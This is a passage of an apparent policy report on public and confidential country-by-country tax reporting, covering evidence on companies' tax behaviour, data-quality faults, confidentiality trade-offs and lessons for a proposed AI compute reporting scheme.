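| All industries covered by the directive | +1.2 to +1.6 (mostly not significant) |
| Energy and utilities | +8.8 to +9.8 |
| Real estate | +7.0 to +7.8 |
| Industrial companies | −0.9 to −0.2 (not significant) |
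| Banks, which are exempt | −9.0 to −6.8 |

After further checks, Soffe and Incerti estimated that tax rates in energy, utilities and real estate rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. Companies in these industries also paid about 45% more tax in cash, so the rates didn't rise only because profits fell. But a similar rise in pharmaceuticals came largely from lower profits, and it disappeared when the sample included British companies.

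Soffe and Incerti attribute the pattern to public attention. They searched European news for articles with words such as "scandal" and "outrage", and found that energy and real estate had received a lot of such coverage in recent years, probably because of high energy prices and housing shortages. Companies in these industries therefore had more reason to fear bad press about tax.

The timing is a little puzzling. Soffe and Incerti suggest that companies paid more tax early so that their rates would look higher when the reports came out. But the first reports cover later financial years, so they won't include tax paid in 2022. Companies had little reason to start so soon unless they needed several years to unwind their arrangements or worried that a sudden jump would attract attention.

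### The global minimum tax

In October 2021, more than 135 countries agreed on a minimum tax for large multinationals. If a company pays less than 15% on its profits in a country, it must pay a top-up. If the software company were large enough to be covered, it would owe roughly another €3.5 million on its €35 million of profit in Country B, which is taxed at 5%. The minimum tax has the same €750 million threshold as the public reports, so a simple comparison of large and small companies can't separate their effects.

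Soffe and Incerti stopped their data at 2023 because the minimum tax first applied in 2024. Companies could still have prepared for it, so the researchers also compared companies that should have been equally exposed to the minimum tax but unequally exposed to bad publicity. They used ESG scores, which rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters, as a sign that investors and the public were watching. In the widest European sample, energy companies with a score raised their tax rates by 9.7 points, compared with 3.5 for those without one. In real estate, the figures were 10.5 and 3.3.

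These differences are weak evidence. The gap between the two groups of energy companies is about six points, but its standard error, calculated from the published estimates, is also about six, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Chance could also easily produce the gap in real estate. Companies with ESG scores also tend to be more important in their markets, and they may have had more low-taxed profit subject to the minimum tax.

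In another test, Soffe and Incerti added American companies to the comparison group, because large American companies also expected to face the minimum tax. They left out large American companies with subsidiaries in the EU, which would have had to publish reports too. The estimate for energy fell to about five points, so the minimum tax may explain part of the original rise. The estimate for real estate stayed large, but large real estate companies had been paying only about 12% in tax before the announcement. That was below the new minimum, so they had good reason to expect higher taxes whatever they had to publish.

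Energy companies had another reason to pay more. In 2022, European governments introduced windfall taxes on the profits these companies made after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The estimates held up when Soffe and Incerti excluded companies known to have paid these taxes, but they caution that the effects are hard to separate fully. Publicity probably contributed to the rise in these two industries, though perhaps by less than five points.

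The study has no estimate for technology and media companies. Soffe and Incerti excluded the industry because several European countries had introduced taxes on digital services, some with the same €750 million threshold, and were rolling them back in 2021. They also excluded consumer businesses such as hotels and shops because of the pandemic. The technology industry matters most for frontier developers, many of which are American and would not have been in a European sample anyway.

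### The exempt banks

The EU exempted banks from the directive because they were already publishing reports under the older rule. Soffe and Incerti compared banks that had revenue above €750 million to smaller banks and found that the large banks' tax rates fell by at least seven percentage points more. They estimate that large banks paid €3.9–6.9 billion less tax a year. The minimum tax can't explain the drop, because it applies to banks too and would have raised their rates.

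Soffe and Incerti think large banks took advantage of a drop in scrutiny. They looked at publications from six tax transparency organisations. Before 2022, most of the single-industry reports were about banks, but afterwards the organisations turned to energy and real estate. The web address where Transparency International once tracked the taxes of Europe's largest banks now leads to a gaming site. The banks' figures were still public, but fewer people seemed to be studying them.

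Some details support this explanation. Tax rates fell less at banks that serve consumers. They also fell less at banks with more than €5 billion of revenue, which journalists are likely to watch regardless of the rules. Share prices of large banks also rose around the time the EU confirmed the exemption.

Even so, seven points is a lot to attribute to campaigners losing interest. Soffe and Incerti cite an estimate that the original rule raised banks' tax rates by about 3.6 points, and other researchers found no rise at all. It would be odd if less attention to the reports had twice the effect of introducing them. Bank profits were also unusual in these years, with the pandemic in 2020 and sharply higher interest rates from 2022. Dropping 2020 from the data made little difference, but large and small banks may have responded differently to the higher interest rates.

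The gains and losses leave the overall result unclear, and Soffe and Incerti call the net effect on tax revenue "ambiguous".

### What investors expected

Investors can react to a rule before anyone can measure its effects. Negotiators announced a surprise agreement on the directive late on 1 June 2021, and Müller and colleagues studied how the share prices of 687 European companies it covered then changed. They compared each company's change with the change that the wider market's movement would normally predict. If Birch's shares would normally have risen by 1% but rose by 0.4%, the announcement appears to have cost its shareholders about 0.6% of the value of their shares.

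Over periods of up to three days, the companies lost between 0.48% and 0.65% of their value on average, or €47–64 billion in total. The fall was larger for companies more exposed to public criticism, which suggests that investors expected them to avoid less tax. It was also larger for very profitable companies and for those that had published little about where they did business. Investors apparently also worried that competitors would learn from the reports.

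The size of the fall gives a rough idea of how much more tax investors expected. A company with a 25% tax rate keeps €75 of every €100 of profit. If its rate rose permanently to 32%, it would keep €68, and its shares should lose about 9% of their value. A fall of 0.6% corresponds to a rise in the tax rate of only about half a percentage point, even if none of the fall came from fear of competitors. The full effect could be larger, because EU governments had moved towards the agreement in February and investors may have already expected it. But it is hard to believe they expected a rise of close to seven percentage points.

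That fits the weak average effect in Soffe and Incerti's study better than the large rises in tax in energy and real estate. In those two industries, they found no significant share price reaction among the large companies that would have to publish. They suggest investors had heard the news earlier in the year. Alternatively, something other than publicity may have caused much of the later rise in tax.

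### Oil, gas and mining

Oil, gas and mining companies have to publish more detailed figures. Under a European law adopted in 2013, they must disclose payments of more than €100,000 to governments, by country and by project. Canada introduced a similar law soon after. The host government should already know what a company paid it, so these laws rely mainly on outside pressure. They may also help detect payments that an official concealed from the rest of the government.

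Johannesen and Larsen studied share prices around four steps in the passage of the European law. Prices fell by between 2% and 6% when the European Parliament first endorsed the idea in 2011, and again when negotiators reached agreement in 2013. The lower figures come from comparing the companies with oil, gas and mining companies listed outside Europe. The final votes had no clear effect, probably because investors already expected the law to pass. Preparing the reports would cost only about $0.3 million per company, so investors must have feared something else, such as higher payments to governments or the loss of commercial secrets.

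Linder and Marbuah (2019) found no systematic fall in share prices when Canada introduced its law. Share prices alone therefore don't settle whether investors thought these laws would matter.

Evidence on what companies paid is stronger. In *The Effect of Mandatory Extraction Payment Disclosures*, Rauter (2020) used host countries' own records, which cover the years before and after the laws took effect. Because countries introduced the laws at different times between 2014 and 2017, he could compare companies that had started publishing with companies that hadn't. Companies that had to publish increased their payments to host governments by about 12%. The increase was larger at companies that campaigners had targeted or the media covered heavily, as one would expect if public pressure caused it.

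But the same companies cut their new investment by 28% relative to competitors that didn't have to publish. In African auctions for oil and gas licences, the companies that had to publish made fewer bids and won less often. Their competitors invested more, so some of the 28% reflects business moving to them. When a licence went to a company not covered by the rules, output per well fell by about 3.5 percentage points relative to licences that went to covered companies. A host country could therefore receive more from each company that published and still lose some projects.

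Rauter blames this mainly on the laws covering only some competitors. An AI scheme could have the same problem if a reporting developer withdrew from a country because its figures there looked bad, and a developer outside the scheme took its customers. This would happen only if publication did real harm to the reporting developer, but the same harm is what makes publication likely to change behaviour.

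### Australia's first reports

Australia's first 382 reports, released in November 2026, cover 201 groups headquartered in Australia and 181 headquartered abroad, according to Leigh and Mulino. Most of these groups have financial years that end on 30 June. Many foreign companies use the calendar year and will appear in the next release, so the Australian Taxation Office warns in *New transparency milestone makes large business tax data public* (2026) against treating the first release as complete.

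Australia already published the income and tax of large companies, but only for their Australian businesses. Readers can now compare those businesses with the rest of the group. Apple's figures for Singapore show how much this adds. *New Australian Data Shed Even More Light on Tax Avoidance*, by the American tax policy institute ITEP, compares them with the annual report that Apple had sent its shareholders a week earlier, which covers the following financial year.

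| Apple | Annual report to shareholders | Australian report |
|---|---|---|
| Profit in Singapore | Not given | Nearly $37 billion, a quarter of the worldwide total |
| Tax in Singapore | Only that activities there cut Apple's worldwide tax by $2.7 billion | 9.4% of profit |
| Share of worldwide revenue in Singapore | Not given | 3% |
| Share of worldwide staff in Singapore | Not given | 2% |
| Subsidiaries named | 20, none in Singapore | 255, without their locations |

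If Apple had recorded its profit in proportion to its staff, Singapore would have had about $3 billion, which is $34 billion less than Apple recorded there. Staff numbers are a crude guide, but shareholders can now ask about this gap, which they could not have calculated before.

The reports can reveal even more about private companies, which publish little else. The FACT Coalition points to Sazerac, a privately owned American whiskey company that recorded more than 90% of its worldwide profit in Switzerland, where it had about 1% of its staff and no sales to outside customers.

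Campaigners quickly began analysing the data. ITEP published its analysis the day after the release. Four days later, Quantrill reported in *Who is dodging what and where?* that a colleague at the Centre for International Corporate Tax Accountability and Research, which had lobbied for the law, was going through the data for an Australian news site. He named Singapore and Switzerland as the havens that stood out so far.

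None of this shows that companies have changed what they do. The reports cover a year that ended before they were published, and there are no earlier Australian reports to compare them with. Companies also knew the law was coming, so some may have changed their arrangements before the first reports. Next year's reports will allow a comparison, but the global minimum tax will complicate it. If Apple's rate in Singapore rises from 9.4% towards 15%, the minimum tax will be a more obvious explanation than bad publicity.

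## How good are the data in tax country reports?

Tax country reports are good enough to help an inspector decide which companies to question, but much less reliable for measuring how much profit companies shift in total. In the early years, many companies probably counted the same profit in several countries, and the figures alone don't show which ones did. Most of the first public reports under the EU directive contain all the required figures, but for only some of the countries where the company operates.

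These faults don't invalidate the findings on whether reporting changed companies' behaviour, because most of that research used company accounts or tax records rather than the reports.

### Counting the same profit three times

Suppose a French factory belongs to a Dutch holding company, which belongs to an American parent. The factory earns €100 million, pays €25 million of tax in France and sends the remaining €75 million to the Dutch company as a dividend. The Dutch company passes the money on to the parent. Neither the Netherlands nor the United States taxes the dividend, because France has already taxed the profit.

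| € million | Profit earned there | Profit recorded if dividends count | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| Netherlands | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| United States | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Whole group | 100 | 250 | 25 |

The factory's profit now appears three times, once in full and twice as the €75 million left after tax. The group seems to pay 10% tax when it actually pays 25%. The Dutch row shows €75 million of untaxed profit and perhaps two employees, so it looks like the software company's subsidiary in Country B, even though the group hasn't shifted any profit out of France.

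Reported profit can include dividends from a company's own subsidiaries, because the original instructions excluded these dividends from revenue but didn't cover profit. Some governments then told companies to exclude them from profit, others said to include them, and the rest gave no guidance. According to the OECD's *Important disclaimer regarding the limitations of the Country-by-Country report statistics* (2023), nobody knows which method companies used in most of the reports filed at the time. The reports don't show which subsidiary owns which, so a reader can't trace the dividends and remove them. The dividends may distort profit most in the parent's own country, where dividends from the whole group arrive. The distortion can also change sharply from year to year, because a parent can leave profits abroad for several years and then bring them home all at once.

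The OECD closed the gap in November 2019 with guidance that excluded these dividends from profit. In its *Anonymised and aggregated Country-by-Country reporting data*, a set of answers to common questions, the OECD expected the problem to persist until the figures for financial years starting in 2020. But its *Country-by-country reporting statistics* (2026), which covers 2023, still warns that profits may include dividends from within the group. Users of the older figures have to make their own corrections, as the campaign group Tax Justice Network's *The 500 billion dollar decision for the world Methodology note* (2026) does for the early years of its sample.

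Revenue has a similar problem, because companies add up the figures of all their subsidiaries in a country without removing sales between them. If one German subsidiary sells a machine to another for €10 million, and the second sells it to a customer for €12 million, the report shows €22 million of revenue in Germany. This doesn't inflate profit, so profit margins look lower than they are.

### Entities with no tax residence

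Some parts of a company are not tax resident in any country. The report lists them in a separate row labelled "stateless". These entries are often innocent, though the label sounds suspicious.

Many stateless entities are partnerships whose owners pay the tax. Suppose two Canadian companies in the same group own a Canadian partnership that earns €50 million. The partnership's profit appears in the stateless row with no tax next to it. The two owners also record the €50 million in the Canadian row, along with the tax they pay on it. The report therefore shows €100 million of profit, half of it apparently untaxed.

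The same row can contain companies that actually escape tax. For example, if Northland taxes companies managed there and Southland taxes companies registered there, a company registered in Northland and managed from Southland is resident in neither, and its profit may go untaxed. The row can also include partnerships with owners in another country, whose profit goes untaxed if each country's tax authority assumes the other is taxing it.

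In 2024 the OECD told governments to separate stateless entities from domestic and foreign ones when compiling statistics. Researchers can now leave out the stateless row more easily, but they still can't tell how much of it belongs to ordinary partnerships and how much to companies that pay no tax anywhere.

### How much the estimates changed

For 2016, the US Treasury's country-by-country data showed American companies making $39 billion of profit in Puerto Rico, while its data from another tax form showed $10 billion. The country reports cover fewer companies, so their total should have been lower. Blouin and Robinson (2020), in *Double counting accounting*, use this example to argue that researchers had trusted such figures too readily.

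Blouin and Robinson mainly criticized an older source, a compulsory government survey of American multinationals that researchers had used for decades to estimate profit shifting. The double counting in the survey comes from an accounting rule, not from dividends. Each foreign subsidiary must include in its income the profits of any foreign subsidiary it owns, whether or not it receives any cash. In their example, a Dutch subsidiary earns $45 after tax and owns a German one that earns $280. The Dutch subsidiary reports $325 and the German one $280, for a total of $605, although together they earned only $325. Some groups have ten layers of subsidiaries, so the survey can count the profit at the bottom ten times.

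This duplicated income grew from 27% of the foreign subsidiaries' total net income in 1990 to 67% in 2016. By then almost 80% of it was in tax havens, where companies tend to place their holding companies. When Blouin and Robinson removed the duplicated income, the share of American companies' 2013 foreign profits located in a handful of havens fell from about 55% to 35%.

The effect on estimates of lost tax was much larger. The economist Clausing had calculated that profit shifting cost the United States 30–45% of its corporate tax revenue in 2012, or $77–111 billion. Using the same method with corrected data, Blouin and Robinson got 4–8%, or about $10 billion at the low end. The estimate fell so far because the error had affected every step of the calculation. It had overstated profits in havens, understated tax rates there, and overstated how readily companies move profits in response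 to tax.

A later correction to a different source changed less. Altshuler, Boller and Suárez Serrato (2024), in *Turning on the Light*, matched American companies' tax filings with their published group accounts, which shouldn't contain this kind of double counting. Removing dividends between related subsidiaries brought the two figures much closer and cut measured foreign earnings in 2016 by 30%. But estimates of how strongly reported profits respond to tax rates stayed about the same. Altshuler and colleagues still found a stronger response in havens, which Blouin and Robinson did not find in the corrected survey data.

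The scale of profit shifting is therefore still in dispute, and $10 billion is not a new consensus figure. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022) estimated in *The Missing Profits of Nations* that multinationals shift 36% of their profits to tax havens worldwide. They based this on statistics showing that foreign-owned companies in several low-tax countries are around ten times as profitable as local ones. Double counting has probably inflated some well-known estimates, but that doesn't show that profit shifting is small.

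### The OECD's warnings

Many tax authorities add up the confidential reports they receive and send the totals to the OECD, which publishes them. The OECD attaches a "health warning" to the totals and advises against using them to calculate effective tax rates, which is one of their most obvious uses.

Double counting is the main reason, but there are others. Pension funds and university hospitals can appear in the totals although they pay no corporate tax, which makes the average rate look too low. The tax column also leaves out deferred tax. A company that deducts the whole cost of a machine from its taxable profit in one year, but spreads the cost over ten years in its accounts, will seem lightly taxed in the first year and heavily taxed afterwards. The totals don't separate royalties from interest or include trademarks and patents, so readers couldn't tell from them that the software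 company had moved its trademark to Country B. According to OECD guidance, nobody can draw definitive conclusions about profit shifting from these totals alone.

The 2026 edition covers more than 9,400 groups. Of the 109 jurisdictions that had made reporting compulsory, 60 supplied figures and another five had received no reports. Many of the missing jurisdictions receive only a few reports, so the share of reports missing is smaller than the share of jurisdictions missing. For the previous year, the OECD estimated that 54 jurisdictions had supplied about 98% of all reports filed worldwide.

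The level of detail is a bigger limitation. Germany breaks its figures down into 168 jurisdictions, but Ireland and Sweden give only continents, so the Irish totals don't show how much profit Irish groups have in Bermuda. According to Blouin and Robinson, Britain was refusing in 2020 to publish its figures until the problem with dividends was solved. It now gives the most detailed breakdown, with 215 jurisdictions.

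Changes in which jurisdictions supply data also make it hard to compare years. In the 2022 figures, companies had 18% of their profits but only 4% of their staff in "investment hubs", small economies such as Luxembourg that attract very large foreign investments. For 2023, the shares were 25% and 6%. These figures don't establish that profit shifting jumped, because the share of staff rose by an even larger proportion than the share of profits, and some of the increase may be due to more jurisdictions supplying data.

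The gap between profits and staff is still large enough to be worth investigating. But some of it may be double counting, because holding companies, which are the most likely to receive dividends from elsewhere in the group, are especially common in the hubs.

### Mistakes in the filings

Companies also make simpler mistakes. The OECD's *Common errors made by MNE groups in preparing Country-by-Country reports* (2025) lists 28 that tax authorities keep finding. Some companies mix several currencies in one table, or write figures in thousands when the form requires full amounts. Others include cents, so €1,234.56 becomes €123,456 if software deletes the decimal point. Some reports have columns in the wrong order, so that a company seems to have millions of employees and a few hundred euros' worth of buildings. A few companies appear to have copied most of the previous year's figures.

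A computer can catch many of these mistakes, and tax authorities run automatic checks when a company files its report and again before or after they exchange it. Absurd mistakes are therefore likely to do less harm than subtle ones. Including dividends in profit, which is also on the list, is harder to catch because the resulting figures look plausible.

Missing or wrong taxpayer identification numbers are a particular problem, according to the OECD. An inspector who learns that a subsidiary earned €35 million must identify the taxpayer before looking up its file. The OECD doesn't say how common any of the errors on its list are, so the list is more useful as a guide for companies than as a measure of data quality.

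An inspector who finds an odd figure can at least ask the company to explain it, but someone who has only the OECD's totals can't tell which company reported it.

### The first European filings

Because Romania started early, its reports offer a first test of the EU directive. In July 2026, Aliprandi and colleagues at the EU Tax Observatory, a research group, published a study of the first two years of these reports. They found 164 reports from 144 multinationals and read each one in full. Almost all the companies were headquartered outside the EU, including 66 in the United States, because most European groups did not have to report yet.

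Two of the results are encouraging. Companies gave all six required figures in 91% of the reports, though the test was generous, since a figure counted as present if it appeared in at least one row. Most of the companies were also new to this kind of disclosure. In 2022, 36 multinationals voluntarily published figures for Romania. In 2023 the number was 160, and 128 of them had not done so the year before.

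From the OECD's totals, Aliprandi and colleagues estimated that 569 groups from outside the EU should have published reports under Romania's rule, and that only 20% of them had. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the OECD counts groups whose Romanian subsidiaries are too small for the rule to apply. But the average subsidiary was well above the size threshold, so this probably explains little of the gap. Romania has no specific penalty for failing to publish, and some companies may not have known about the rule, which no other country had introduced yet.

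The reports also varied widely in how many countries they covered.

| Countries with their own row | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Romania only | 49 | 30% |
| Romania and at least one country on the EU's list of non-cooperative tax jurisdictions | 10 | 6% |
| Several countries, but only ones the rules require | 75 | 46% |
| Several countries, including some the rules don't require | 19 | 12% |
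| Every country | 11 | 7% |

A company that gave all six figures for Romania and nothing for anywhere else passed the first test but told readers very little about the group. Aliprandi and colleagues therefore classed reports as incomplete if they left out required countries or figures, as 38% did. In 35 of these 63 reports, the subsidiary said its parent had not supplied the data. Companies relied on the safeguard clause in another 21, cited uncertainty about the rules in three, and gave no credible explanation in four.

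These results may not be typical of later reports. Companies that avoid the most tax have the strongest reason not to publish, so the sample may make multinationals look better than they are. But some of the gaps should close now that the rule applies across the EU and all companies have to use the same form.

### The residual line

In the 104 reports that covered countries besides Romania but did not list every country separately, the residual line accounted for 71% of profits and 74% of revenues.

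The residual line was large mainly because it included companies' home countries, rather than because companies were hiding business. An American company usually does most of its business in the United States, which is neither in the EU nor on the EU's list. The line was far smaller for the few companies that gave their home country its own row.

| Share of the group's total in the residual line | Revenue | Profit | Employees |
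|---|---|---|---|
| Home country inside the residual line (72 multinationals) | 82% | 77% | 75% |
| Home country in its own row (8 multinationals) | 18% | 8% | 31% |

Eight companies are too few for the exact percentages to be reliable, but the OECD's totals show a similar pattern. For example, American multinationals have about 66% of their revenue at home. The residual line should therefore shrink once European groups report, because their home countries will have their own rows.

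A reader can't separate the American shops and offices from a subsidiary in Bermuda. Booking Holdings' residual line shows a loss of about $840 million before tax, but also about $440 million of tax paid. Companies don't normally pay that much tax on a loss, so the line probably combines large losses in some countries with taxed profits in others. Nobody outside the company can tell which countries these were.

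The EU's list was supposed to keep the most suspicious places out of the residual line, but it does this poorly. It is based on certain standards for tax rules and cooperation, which a country can meet while taxing profits very lightly. Listed countries account for only about 1% of the foreign profits in the world's confidential reports. Bermuda was not on the list for the years in the study, but companies that gave it a separate row anyway reported a tax rate of 0% and €3.5 million of profit per employee. Trinidad and Tobago was on the list, and companies there paid a tax rate of 28%.

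### Parents that kept the figures

PepsiCo's two Romanian subsidiaries asked their American parent for the group's figures, but reported that PepsiCo "did not make this information available to the subsidiaries". IBM's subsidiary and Apple's said much the same. The report from Apple's subsidiary has a single row, with $72 million of revenue, $32 million of profit and 23 employees. Nestlé, Pfizer, Microsoft and Procter & Gamble also withheld their figures from their Romanian subsidiaries.

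A parent company can legally withhold figures from its EU subsidiary. EU law puts the reporting duty on the subsidiary, whose managers are responsible only "to the best of their knowledge and ability", so a one-country report that mentions the missing figures may be all the law requires. The parent can publish a full report itself, but it has no reason to if it doesn't want to disclose anything.

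The EU's choice of who must report seems to have mattered a great deal in these refusals. Cost can hardly explain them, because large American companies already prepare country-by-country figures for a confidential report to the Internal Revenue Service. Apple also supplied Australia with figures for Singapore and other countries, because Australia places the duty on the parent company and can fine it.

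If nothing changes, a parent company that refuses could end up with a separate one-country report in each member state. A researcher could combine these to see the group's business in Europe, but not its profits in Singapore or the United States.

In June 2026 Microsoft and Procter & Gamble published reports covering many countries, and Microsoft's received a lot of press attention. It isn't clear why they changed their minds, and two examples are not enough to show that other companies will follow.

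### Which faults a better rule could fix

The faults fall into four groups, and most of them have a known remedy.

| Type of fault | Main examples | Possible remedy | How far it would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Dividends counted as profit; partnerships counted twice | Exact instructions from the start; separate labels for different stateless entities | A lot for new reports, very little for old ones |
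| Coverage | Companies that don't file; parents that withhold figures | Penalties; a duty on the parent | Probably a lot, but harder to enforce against a parent with few assets in the country |
| Geography | Residual line; a list that misses low-tax countries | A row for every country, or at least for the parent's home | Almost completely |
| Access | Reports scattered across company websites in different formats | One public database and one machine-readable format | Almost completely |

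Definitions are the most urgent thing to get right because mistakes in them are the hardest to fix later. The OECD excluded dividends from profit with a single sentence, but added it three years after companies had started collecting the data. Few companies are likely to correct their reports for 2016, so the early figures will probably always be doubtful. An AI country report would need clear definitions from its first year, for instance to prevent two companies from counting the same chips.

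Poor access to the reports is the easiest fault to fix. Aliprandi and colleagues had to search websites in several languages and copy figures out of PDFs by hand. For financial years starting in 2025 or later, EU companies must use a common machine-readable format, but no central site collects the reports. The EU could add them to its database of company disclosures, which will open in July 2027. Australia's tax office avoids the problem by publishing all the reports itself.

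Aliprandi and colleagues also recommend adding a compulsory "nothing omitted" box to the form. Companies must say what they have left out, but they don't have to confirm that they have left out nothing. Almost half of the Romanian reports lacked the section on omissions. Most of those were otherwise complete, but 27 covered only some countries, and readers couldn't tell whether the company had followed the rules or withheld information without saying so. The box would settle the question, or at least make a false answer easier to punish.

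Better rules can't do much about the limits of the table. Tax and accounting rules will still recognise profits at different times, and a row with high profits and few employees won't show how the profits got there. More columns would help but would also make more work for companies. A separate row for every country would add very little work, because the confidential report already requires one. Companies that object to separate rows are mostly worried about who would read them.

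## What does confidentiality protect, and what does it cost?

Secrecy spares companies some commercial harm, which seems serious for mining companies and small for most others. It has also kept many poorer countries from seeing the tax reports, because their governments haven't met the conditions for receiving them. For AI, the case for secrecy is much stronger for data centre addresses than for national totals. But so few companies build frontier models that a national total can reveal one company's figure.

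### The tax bargain

Tax authorities get the confidential reports on condition that they use them only to assess the risk of profit shifting and to compile statistics. The OECD's *BEPS Action 13 on Country-by-Country Reporting* (2017) does not allow them to adjust a company's tax based on the table alone.

In the software company's table, for example, 500 of the 504 employees work in Country A. The authority there may not use that share to assign A €39.7 million of the group's €40 million profit and tax it. But it may ask for the royalty contract, and find out who developed the trademark and what unrelated companies pay for similar ones. If a fair royalty turns out to be €10 million instead of €35 million, the authority can add €25 million to the taxable profit in A. An inspector can also use the list of subsidiaries to follow up a tip from elsewhere, even if nothing in the table looks odd.

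The OECD set the limit because the table doesn't show which subsidiary did the work or took the risks. A tax bill based on it could easily be wrong, and two countries might tax the same profit. A government that breaks the rule must promptly concede the disputed tax when it negotiates with the other country. It must also report the breach, and its partners may suspend the exchange of reports after consulting it.

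### Countries left out

To receive reports, a government must have its own reporting law, keep the data secure and show that it will use the data properly. If it can't meet the condition on use, it can't demand the report from a local subsidiary instead, because the OECD applies the same condition to those demands.

The OECD reviewed 142 jurisdictions in 2025. According to EY's *OECD releases outcomes of eighth peer review on BEPS Action 13* (2025), 107 had passed a check on data security and 89 had satisfied the reviewers about how they would use the reports. The other 53, more than a third of the total, had not satisfied the reviewers about use. Some of them may not want the reports, since a country without a corporate tax has little use for them.

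Many African governments do want these reports. *Tapping into the potential of public country-by-country reporting for African countries*, from the campaign group Tax Justice Network Africa, counts 18 African countries with a reporting law in March 2026. Only seven of them had activated the exchange of reports: Kenya, Mauritius, Nigeria, Senegal, Seychelles, South Africa and Tunisia. The count of seven may be slightly low, because the tax news site RegFollower reported that Singapore added Cameroon to its exchange partners in 2025.

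Abagna, in *Strengthening Africa’s tax governance*, describes a workshop in Lusaka in March 2025 for officials from Benin, Ethiopia, Ghana, Malawi, Tanzania and Zambia. None of the six countries was receiving company reports, so the officials practised on figures that companies had published voluntarily. Benin signed the main exchange agreement in January 2026, according to the OECD's *Signatories of the Multilateral Competent Authority Agreement* (2026), but must still activate the exchange with each partner separately.

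Tax Notes (2020) reported that an official from one developing country put the cost of the necessary systems at $1 million. That may be little compared with the tax at stake, but the tax authority has to spend it before it receives any reports. It may also struggle to follow up on what it finds in them. Officials said in February 2026 that other countries often deny developing countries' requests for taxpayer information (Pinner, *Developing Nations See Tax Data Swaps Lacking Reciprocity*).

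The best estimate of what access is worth comes from *Don't Fear the Sunlight*, an early draft by Boie-Wegener and Olbert (2026). The paper uses differences in when countries activated their exchange relationships. Nigeria, for example, adopted reporting in 2018 and activated exchanges with 68 partners, while Kenya joined the agreement only in 2022 and had no active partners at that point. In countries outside the World Bank's high-income group, a fairly large increase in access (one standard deviation) was associated with 8% more corporate tax revenue. A similar increase in access between two countries was associated with about 22% more foreign investment.

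Boie-Wegener and Olbert think the conditions on secrecy and use are part of the reason, because companies prefer to invest where officials can't use information against them arbitrarily. If so, the conditions do some good, though they also shut some countries out. But governments that meet them may also be improving their tax administration in other ways. Investment from multinationals whose reports the country did not receive also rose, by 5–11%. That could reflect better institutions, as the researchers believe, or unrelated reforms.

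Tax Justice Network Africa would prefer the reports to be public, so that no government would have to pass a security test to read them. The EU has made part of the table public, but lets companies withhold some figures.

### The safeguard clause

The EU's safeguard clause covers only figures whose publication would seriously harm a company's commercial position, and they can be withheld for at most five years. The company must say what it has left out and why, but the directive doesn't require anyone to approve the omission first. Companies can't use the clause for countries on the EU's list of non-cooperative tax jurisdictions.

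Aliprandi and colleagues found that companies had used the clause in 21 of the first 164 Romanian reports. In 14 of these, they withheld the figures for whole countries. In the other seven, they left out either particular columns or almost everything.

| Company | What it withheld | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amgen | All countries except Romania and those on the EU's list | Disadvantage against competitors |
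| Colgate-Palmolive | Revenue, in every country | Many direct competitors in Romania don't have to publish |
| Lockheed Martin | All countries except Romania | Figures such as accumulated earnings could expose sensitive business data |
| International Distribution Services (parcels) | All figures by country | Competitors could copy its strategies or adjust their prices |

Some companies objected mainly to publishing before their competitors did, and that objection no longer holds now that the rule applies across the EU. Colgate-Palmolive's objection will last longer, because some competitors will always be too small for the rule to cover. Lockheed Martin's is harder to believe, since it is not obvious how a rival could use the group's accumulated earnings in, say, Poland to win a contract. Lockheed Martin's Romanian subsidiary also said that the parent hadn't supplied the group's data, so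 the subsidiary may have had little to withhold.

In 11 of the 21 reports, the company promised to disclose everything once the rule applied throughout the EU. There is some reason to doubt these promises. The Fair Tax Foundation examined 91 follow-up reports from companies, whether or not they had used the clause, and found that only a handful of companies tended to improve.

A five-year delay would make an AI report almost useless for oversight. Figures withheld in December 2021, before ChatGPT existed, would not come out until December 2026.

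### The American dispute over oil and mining payments

In 2010, the US Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, to make oil, gas and mining companies report what they paid governments for each project. The SEC's first rule, adopted in 2012, required every company to publish its full report. The American Petroleum Institute, an industry lobby, and other business groups sued, and a federal court in Washington struck down the rule in July 2013.

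The court gave two reasons. First, the SEC had wrongly assumed that the law required it to publish each company's full report. The law required companies to report to the SEC, and the SEC to publish a compilation as far as practicable. Second, the SEC had not properly justified its refusal to exempt payments in countries that forbade disclosure. Companies had named Angola, Cameroon, China and Qatar as such countries, and the SEC had accepted that the lack of an exemption could cost companies billions of dollars.

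The court therefore didn't rule that publication was illegal or even unwise. The SEC issued a second rule in 2016, which Congress overturned in early 2017. The third rule, from December 2020, still requires public reports, but companies can combine similar projects in the same region and leave out payments that foreign law forbids them to disclose. The first reports were due in 2024, fourteen years after Congress passed the law.

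European law has no such exemption, and the feared expulsions don't seem to have happened. Shell has published its payments to the governments of Qatar and China and still does business in both countries. But Rauter found that mining and oil companies cut investment by 28% once they had to publish, while competitors outside the rules gained, which is evidence of real commercial harm. In other industries the harm looks smaller. The European Commission studied the largest banks' confidential figures in 2014 and concluded that publishing them was unlikely to do significant economic damage. When the EU agreed on its wider directive in 2021, the affected companies' shares fell by only about half a percent, probably in part because investors expected the companies to pay more tax.

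Publishing seems most likely to harm a company when its competitors don't have to publish and its important customers dislike publicity. Both conditions could hold for an American AI developer that sells to governments and competes with Chinese companies outside the scheme.

### Reasons for secrecy in AI

The most serious reason for confidentiality is the security of data centres. A saboteur needs an address, and a spy who wants to bribe a technician needs to know which building to watch. A national total of 2.5 billion TPP provides neither. Many of the largest sites' addresses are already public, for example in Epoch AI's directory, so secrecy is most useful for protecting smaller sites and hiding which developer uses which building. Anyone trying to steal a model's weights would want to know where the developer trains its newest model.

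A country total can still help a spy a little. In row B of the specimen table, the developer uses 1.9 of its 2.5 billion TPP for training. If country B has only two large data centres, a spy could narrow the search considerably. If it has only one, the national total is also the figure for that site.

Rivals are a different matter, because they could learn a good deal from totals without knowing any address. Suppose the training figure in row B rises from 0.5 to 1.9 billion TPP in six months. Dividing by 16 gives about 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If the chips run at 40% of their top speed for 90 days, the developer can do the following amount of training:

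1.2 × 10^20 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.7 × 10^26 operations

A rival would then have a rough idea of how large the next model might be, months before its release. That is a fair reason to keep the figure secret until the model is out, when the figure loses most of its value. Disclosure that harms one developer may also help others. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the governor's request, argues that more transparency can improve competition as well as accountability and public trust.

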